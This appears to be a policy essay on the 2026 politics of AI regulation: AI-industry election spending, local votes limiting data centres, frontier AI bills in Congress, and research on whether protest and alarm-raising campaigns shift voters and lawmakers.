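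Leading the Future concentrated on primaries, where fewer people vote and many candidates are unknown. It spent $27.38 million on them, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of a TechCrunch article. It used more than $8 million of that to oppose Bores, the RAISE Act's co-author, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a member of Congress less inclined to regulate AI, if that was its goal. It may have had more success if it wanted to show other state legislators that backing a law like the RAISE Act could hurt them politically.

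But the victory also mobilised supporters of AI safety. After protests from OpenAI's employees, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks largely withdrew from the general election. The largest exception was Graham's race, in which committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the losing side. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, according to Newsweek. That is more than the two AI networks spent in total.

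Public First helped to elect Wiener and Rutinel, both authors of state AI laws, to the next House. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI regulation that its funders oppose. But the network doesn't need most of the candidates it supported to agree with its funders. Its spokesman pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", so a minority of senators could block a law the funders dislike.

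### Forty of 41

Voters' preferences were much clearer when they voted on data centres directly. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, found that opponents won 40 of the 41 local measures on 3 November. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and other developments.

Voters approved 27 measures against data centres. Five were full bans and twelve were partial bans, many of which applied only to large facilities. Three towns in Maine paused development for six months. The others included new zoning rules and a rule in Grove City, Ohio, that voters must approve any development that uses more than 20 megawatts of electricity, 50 acres or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Voters also rejected 13 measures that favoured data centres, including four proposals to rezone land in Wilmington, Ohio.

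Nine of the 40 victories were only statements of opinion. Most of the others belong on the fifth rung of the ladder, binding limits, although each covers a small area. The margins were often wide. In Ohio, a ban on large facilities in Sunbury got 79% of the vote and restrictions in Perry got 87%, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

These towns were not a random sample of the country. A measure usually reaches the ballot because local opponents have organised, and just over half of these contests were in Ohio. Still, national polls also find large majorities against a local data centre, and both Democratic and Republican areas voted for restrictions.

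McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, counted six earlier votes that year, all won by opponents, and four more due in December. Two of the December votes were in Clarksville, Arkansas, where residents needed few signatures to challenge a data centre project. They submitted 425 for each measure, one of which concerned up to $50 billion in bonds for the centre's equipment.

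Many data centre projects already under way will continue despite the new rules. WVXU reports that Ohio has more than 200 data centres planned or under construction, and that most of those with permits will go ahead. State laws often protect developers' existing approvals. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, existing sites may become more valuable because limits on new ones reduce competition. Their owners therefore have less reason to fight the limits than companies that still need a site. Companies can also build elsewhere. Google announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia around the time of the election.

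### Congress before and after the election

In mid-September, with the summer's incidents in the news, neither party had agreed on a plan. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, as saying that the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were working on a bill but had not released it. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Senator John Kennedy as saying that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the weeks after them.

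The law firm Crowell & Moring's guide *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists more than a dozen congressional proposals. The main ones on frontier AI differ greatly in how far they would go.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require audits, risk plans and incident reports, and allow emergency orders to stop a model |
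| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Set up a federal programme to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Make companies able to shut down their systems, and let the government order it |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | Make developers and operators liable when AI agents hack others |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists |

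The FRONTIER Act has attracted the most attention. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The attack cannot have been the bill's origin, because the sponsors had circulated a draft in early June. The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which limits it to a handful of companies. Its duties increase with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or use if the model posed "an imminent catastrophic risk".

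That emergency power makes the bill stronger than California's SB 53, but the Cato Institute warned in an article on the new Congress that a president could use it to punish companies whose models produce content he dislikes. Cato wanted the government to have to persuade a judge before using the power. It also wanted a precise definition of catastrophe, and cited a draft by Anthropic that sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Democrats who want to regulate AI may also worry about abuse of the power while Trump is in office, since his officials would decide when to use it.

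The election changed the bargaining over the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Her version would let stricter state laws stand and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. These changes should please Democrats who disliked the original, but Trahan could lose the Republicans she needs.

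She needs Republican votes because the Democrats have 56 senators, four short of the 60 they need to pass most bills. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, which means 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if everyone votes. Trump said in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, so he seems likely to veto any strict bill. Cato expects only narrow, light measures to survive.

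Democrats also disagreed about who should write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one because it would take work from their own committees. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee with the House and lost the contest for party leader to Chuck Schumer, who had not taken a position. Such disputes have some importance under punctuated equilibrium theory, because new committees often break up old arrangements. More than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a smaller step that caused less conflict. The caucus plans to help write bills and advise Congress when AI systems malfunction.

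Limits on selling AI chips to China had a better chance of passing before the end of the year. Both Johnson and Jeffries supported adding them to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. One version, according to Lau and colleagues, would permanently stop Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Trump could veto the defence bill, as he did in 2020, but Congress overrode that veto. A scandal in November over chip sales and the leadership of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had increased the pressure for limits. Pressure also grew because records showed that the government had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers, though none had been shipped by May. Rivalry with China and suspicion of Nvidia explain this effort better than public fear of AI does.

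### Why towns moved faster than Congress

A town can ban a data centre with powers it already has, without the votes of 60 senators or the president's approval. Local governments have controlled land use for generations, and in many places residents can force a vote by collecting signatures. But to regulate frontier AI, legislators have to define which models are dangerous, find people who can test them and often create a new agency.

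Local campaigners also had a proposal ready. In Ohio, a statewide group of lawyers and residents helped more than a dozen communities draft their measures. Many towns in the Midwest used the same limit of 25 megawatts, which officials can check without knowing how AI works. Safety campaigners have drafts too, but they disagree about whether companies should publish plans, pay for damage or stop development.

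The harms of data centres are also easier to see. People who live near one can hear it and compare their electricity bills, and they know which company to blame. In the August survey, 28% of respondents mentioned environmental damage when they explained their views, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed general distrust of AI or the industry. A vote against a data centre is therefore weak evidence that someone wants rules on dangerous models.

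Most voters also give up little by rejecting a data centre. When Buchanan told focus groups that data centres support services such as Netflix, some people replied that those services already worked well. A town that refuses a site can still use AI that runs elsewhere. A national limit on AI would affect everyone who uses or invests in it, and opponents can say that the limit would help China.

Congress has moved faster on electricity than on AI safety. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect electricity customers from some of the costs of data centres. The bill still needed a final vote, but no frontier AI bill had nearly as much support.

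Campaigners in Ohio are collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment to ban large data centres statewide. Companies would find it harder to avoid than a local ban, because they couldn't just move to the next town. Voters would also risk losing more, since investment in Ohio data centres is projected to reach $40 billion by 2030, bringing jobs and tax revenue, according to a study for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce.

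## Does campaigning to raise alarm work, and can it backfire?

The Ohio residents collecting signatures against data centres assume, like most people who march or petition, that organised pressure changes what voters and lawmakers do. This is hard to test because people protest most where their cause is already popular. If a town with large marches later elects a sympathetic candidate, the marches may have won votes, or the voters may have already agreed with the marchers.

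### Using the weather to measure a protest

Rain helps to separate these explanations, because it keeps people away from a protest without changing their politics. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used it to study the Tea Party, an American conservative movement that held coordinated rallies against taxes and government spending on 15 April 2009. They compared places where it rained that day with places that were about as likely to have rain but stayed dry. The basic calculation is:

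extra votes per protester = (votes in dry places − votes in rainy places) / (protesters in dry places − protesters in rainy places)

Suppose dry counties averaged 900 protesters and rainy ones 500, and Republicans later won 4,000 more votes in the average dry county. Each extra protester would then account for 10 votes (4,000 / 400).

Madestam and colleagues estimated that each protester added between about 7 and 14 Republican votes in the midterm elections of November 2010, more than 18 months after the rallies. Good weather at the rallies also left the local movement stronger and raised public support for its positions. The study found that the protests affected policymaking too, as members of Congress whose districts had large protests voted more conservatively.

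The estimate of 14 people persuaded per protester covers everything that grew out of the first rally. People who met at the rallies probably formed local groups, which then did most of the persuading by recruiting and campaigning until the election. A march that leaves no organisation behind may therefore achieve much less. The Tea Party also had wealthy backers, favourable television coverage and a major party willing to adopt its demands.

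Rain is an imperfect tool for measuring the effect of protests. The political scientist Jonathan Mellon has listed nearly 200 other things that researchers have linked to the weather, any of which might affect an election independently of protest turnout. A storm also covers many neighbouring counties, so a study of thousands of counties contains fewer independent comparisons than it seems to. The direction of the Tea Party result is easier to trust than its exact size.

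The evidence from the German school strikes of 2019 is similar, although most of the strikers were too young to vote. The economist Marc Fabel and his colleagues used mobile phone data to estimate how many people travelled to nearly 4,000 climate protests. After accounting in several ways for how popular the cause already was, they found that stronger local strikes led to more votes for the Greens in state and national elections in 2019 and afterwards. They also found signs that children had changed their parents' minds, that Green politicians had posted more about the climate, and that local newspapers had covered the environment more. Germany already had a Green party that could turn those votes into policy, as it did with the carbon price, but voters who worry about AI have no comparable party.

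### Violence wins attention but can lose votes

The political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5%. To measure the effect of violent protests, he used rainfall in April 1968, when riots followed the murder of Martin Luther King Jr. He estimated that the violence moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans that November, and that this probably decided the presidential election.

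The World's *The power of protest* (2020) reports that the New York Times gave a protest almost three times as much coverage when both police and protesters used violence as when neither did. Peaceful marchers drew attention to civil rights, especially when police or vigilantes attacked them, but violence by protesters shifted attention to crime and public order, which helped the campaigners' opponents. The number of articles would therefore have been a misleading measure of a campaign's success.

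Ryan Enos, another political scientist, warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying these results directly to the present, because racial politics has changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent unrest. His own research on the 1992 Los Angeles riot found that nearby voters became more willing to fund public schools, so violence doesn't always push voters to the right. Peaceful protest may also be less effective for AI. Much of its effect in the 1960s came from pictures of officials beating people who did not fight back, and AI companies have good reason to avoid confronting protesters outside their offices.

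Many disruptive groups use tactics well short of violence, such as blocking roads. Experiments have found that these tactics make people like the group less, but they may help its more moderate allies, an outcome researchers call a positive radical flank effect. In 2022, the sociologist Brent Simpson and his colleagues described imaginary movements for animal rights and climate action to volunteers. When one group used radical tactics, support for a moderate group rose because it looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

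Some evidence of this comes from outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London for several days. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest, had 1,415 people surveyed before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The rise is small, and there was no comparison group because the whole country saw the same news. Greater support for Friends of the Earth also doesn't necessarily mean greater support for a stricter climate law.

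Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, accepts that radicals can help moderates but thinks AI is poorly suited to this. The benefit depends on the public seeing the two as clearly separate. Few people outside the field can tell one AI safety organisation from another, and some of these organisations share funders, so opponents could easily blame all of them for one group's stunt.

### Which warnings about AI make people act?

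Campaigners also have to choose what to warn people about. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, researchers showed 1,063 Americans messages about AI on 20 and 21 October 2025. They had written 18, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question displayed four messages chosen at random and asked which would make the person most likely, and which least likely, to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. A simple score for such a test is:

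score = (times chosen as most likely − times chosen as least likely) / times shown

Each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message that people chose as most likely 1,400 times and as least likely 500 times would score about +0.26. On average, messages about jobs scored highest, those about children scored slightly lower, and those about extinction scored lowest.

Forcing people to choose prevents them from calling every message persuasive, but the results show only how the themes compare with each other. Each question adds one "most" and one "least", so the scores must average zero and some theme must rank low, even if all six would move people to act. The test also had no control group that saw no messages. Most importantly, respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and saying they would contact a representative takes much less effort than doing it.

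Campaigners have reason to be careful with jobs, the winning theme. People in the focus groups cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Extinction ranked slightly higher among 18- to 24-year-olds than overall, at fourth of the six themes.

Social Change Lab planned a test closer to real behaviour. Its funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who say they are concerned and the few who take part in anything. The group's trial in March 2026 randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about one of several harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act and gave them a real petition for AI regulation, which more than a quarter signed.

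| Theme | American message test | British trial (index, highest = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | Not tested | 100 |
| Jobs | Highest | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | Not tested | 38 |
| Children | Second | Not tested separately |
| Extinction | Lowest | 14 |

Extinction came last in both studies, and the result is more convincing because the methods and countries differ. The results for jobs differ between the studies. The middling British score suggests that the most common worry isn't necessarily the one that gets people to act, though it may also reflect differences between the two countries. The index combines several measures, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that one-seventh as many people signed.

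Behaviour outside surveys seems to fit this ranking. About 300 people came to PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures. But signing a local petition is far easier than travelling to a march, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

It is less certain why warnings about extinction do badly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything they have experienced. It acknowledges having no direct experimental evidence of these mechanisms for AI. Climate research gives some reason for doubt, because attempts to make climate change feel closer have had inconsistent results.

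Warnings of catastrophe may struggle to persuade people because they are abstract, rather than because they are about catastrophe. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which the most compelling of several stories was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was set in a hypothetical future, while the others came from real news reports. But a single poisoning is much easier to imagine than human extinction, so the result supports vivid warnings about dangerous AI more than it supports warnings about extinction.

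People can also change their minds about extinction when they hear a full argument. At the Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied, the audience's median estimate of the risk from advanced AI, if developers continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. It rose most among people who had known least about the subject. But the audience had chosen to attend, and they answered the second survey right after the event. The study shows that a talk can change the views of an interested audience, but most voters will see no more than a headline.

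The evidence on making people angry is mixed. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* reports that outraged posts about petitions were shared more, and that more sharing went with more signatures, but that outrage had a negative direct effect on signing once the researchers accounted for sharing. Outrage may therefore reach more people while convincing a smaller proportion of them. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, tested 17 ways of encouraging people to campaign on climate change. The most consistently successful was telling people that acting together works and feels good. Campaigns about AI rarely try this, perhaps because they have few victories to point to.

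### Does one worry crowd out another, or carry over?

Researchers who work on bias and misinformation have often complained that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present harms or about benefits (University of Zurich, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*). The headlines about catastrophe increased fear of catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry in every case.

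This is good evidence about concern, but weaker evidence about salience or the legislative agenda, because a legislature has limited time to debate AI. Even if reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about biased hiring software, a committee that spends the spring on loss of control may never get to the bill on hiring.

Campaigners who want to begin with everyday harms need public concern about jobs, children or data centres to lead to rules on catastrophic risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that it could, because a law prompted by chatbots that encouraged teenagers to kill themselves might require companies to test models before release, submit to audits, pay for damage and protect whistleblowers. All of these would also help against larger dangers. The paper notes that air quality, wildlife and energy security were once separate subjects, before people grouped them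 together as "the environment". It offers this as a heuristic, not a prediction, and acknowledges that lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots.

No experiment has tested the whole path from campaigning to public concern to policy. The closest is an online experiment by Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, in which negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message made little difference. The experiment shows that environmental worry can increase demand for rules, but the participants may have wanted rules about electricity rather than AI.

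In a simple, direct test, researchers could show some people a message about a local data centre, show others nothing, and ask both groups whether the government should be able to stop the release of a dangerous AI model. They would need about 1,600 people in each group to detect a difference of five percentage points reliably. Adding a question about electricity prices would show whether the message had raised support for AI rules in general or only for the rule most closely related to it.

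A campaign about one harm can help to bring about a much broader law. Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old, died in 2017 after Instagram had shown her large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm. Her father's campaign helped to build support for the Online Safety Act of 2023, which covers many other harms and lets the regulator extend its rules. One regulator can deal with these harms together because they involve the same companies and the same kinds of product. The precedent is encouraging for campaigners, but it may not extend to the risk of an AI model escaping its controls, because people who are good at keeping self-harm posts away from children may not know how to test for that.

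### The case for a mass movement

Supporters of public campaigns think that experts have good proposals but no power to get them adopted. Amba Kak, who helps to run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has focused on government policy for years. In the institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, she concludes that policy work will fail "unless power is built from below", and that people need to see that AI affects their material lives. Culpepper's theory of quiet politics, which holds that companies have the advantage when voters aren't paying attention, supports her view.

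A broad movement might also last longer than good relationships with a few officials, who change jobs or lose elections. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that recruiting ordinary people may be the only way for the field to get what it wants.

Campaigners on AI have difficulty uniting people who want different things. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), Social Change Lab observed that protests about AI remained local and separate, whereas the climate movement had combined scattered concerns into one demand. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found little in common between striking Hollywood writers, residents opposing a data centre and researchers writing about superintelligence. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab suggested that such groups could meet regularly to look for a shared aim, though she was not sure they would find one.

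### The case for quiet work

In September 2025, Leicht made the most detailed argument against a public movement on AI. He wrote that useful policies change as the technology does. A movement that had demanded a pause at the level of GPT-4, or rules based on a fixed amount of training computation, would soon have been campaigning for something unworkable. A small group of experts can quickly drop an old proposal, but people who have marched for it may call that a betrayal.

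It would also be hard to tell whether a campaign about extinction risk from AI was working, because nobody can measure a reduction in that risk. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits when the numbers justify it. Some apparent victories may also be harmful. For example, if public pressure persuades AI companies to stop releasing their most powerful models, the companies may keep using them internally, where outsiders can't examine them.

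Leicht's other main worry was credibility. He attributed the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws partly to opposition that senators believed was genuine. Politicians treat a few thousand callers as a sign of what many other voters think, so the calls lose their value if someone can show that a foundation paid to organise them. He preferred narrow groups that speak for particular people. His example was Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children.

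The events of 2026 support parts of both cases. Local opponents of data centres won nearly all their votes, as Leicht might have expected of narrow groups with their own grievances. But those victories put no limits on frontier models, and such limits still require either a broader movement or persuasive experts. His fear that lawmakers would dismiss public worry as manufactured looks less serious now that many independent polls have found it among respondents activists didn't choose.

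California's earthquake rules show that experts can win strict laws without a mass movement. But no industry profited from earthquakes, and engineers could agree on what made a building safe. Experts who seek AI rules without a public campaign face companies that know more than officials do and can pay for their own experts. This approach seems best suited to details the companies can accept, such as the disclosure rules in SB 53, and least suited to limits that would be very expensive for them. A public campaign can help more with those limits, provided that someone has written a workable bill before the public mobilizes.

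### How alarm can go wrong

Publicity that attracts supporters can also make an issue partisan. *The current AI strategic landscape*, by a veteran of campaigns on climate and inequality, warns that AI safety will be in serious trouble if it becomes a dispute between left and right, and says this is already happening. By October 2026, Democrats were 16 points more likely than Republicans to call AI bad for society. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* advises campaigners to fight only the political battles they can't avoid, such as those over liability or treaties, and not to share their opinions on issues like immigration or the Middle East. That advice is easier for a small expert group to follow than for a coalition whose members joined because of those other opinions.

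The choice of messenger carries the same risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a campaign to convince the public that superintelligent AI could end civilisation, in which one safety advocate appeared in a viral video with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Such a video can reach millions of people but make it harder for Republicans to take up the cause. The campaign also included sponsored posts and an eight-week fellowship for online creators, who had to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society. Opponents could cite both as proof that the alarm was paid for.

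Repeated warnings may stop working if nothing seems to happen. The risk is greatest for campaigners who predict a date. Those who warn of danger in 2027 will be discredited if that year's models turn out to be harmless, even if the danger arrives in 2032. Leaving out the date is safer but makes it easier for people to put the problem off. There is little direct evidence of fatigue about AI so far, since concern was still rising in the autumn of 2026. But interest in hurricanes fell after the pandemic, even though people could see the storms they were being warned about.

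Lawmakers who feel pressure to do something may also pick whatever is quickest. Leicht expected many policies to satisfy voters who want "AI regulation" without making advanced systems any safer. Some safety advocates see Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops as a warning, because the protests succeeded but the rules followed public fears rather than what most scientists considered dangerous. These advocates would rather have politicians who understand the risk than ones who merely fear voters.

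Finally, a campaign that looks likely to win gives its opponents a reason to organise. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* predicts that companies will call concern about AI a moral panic, and President Trump's claim that the warnings were a hoax had much the same effect. The industry's spending against Alex Bores also showed state legislators that they could face similar opposition if they sponsored a safety law. A movement can offset that threat only if it can defend the politicians who take its side, which requires volunteers, donors and voters who are still paying attention at the next election.
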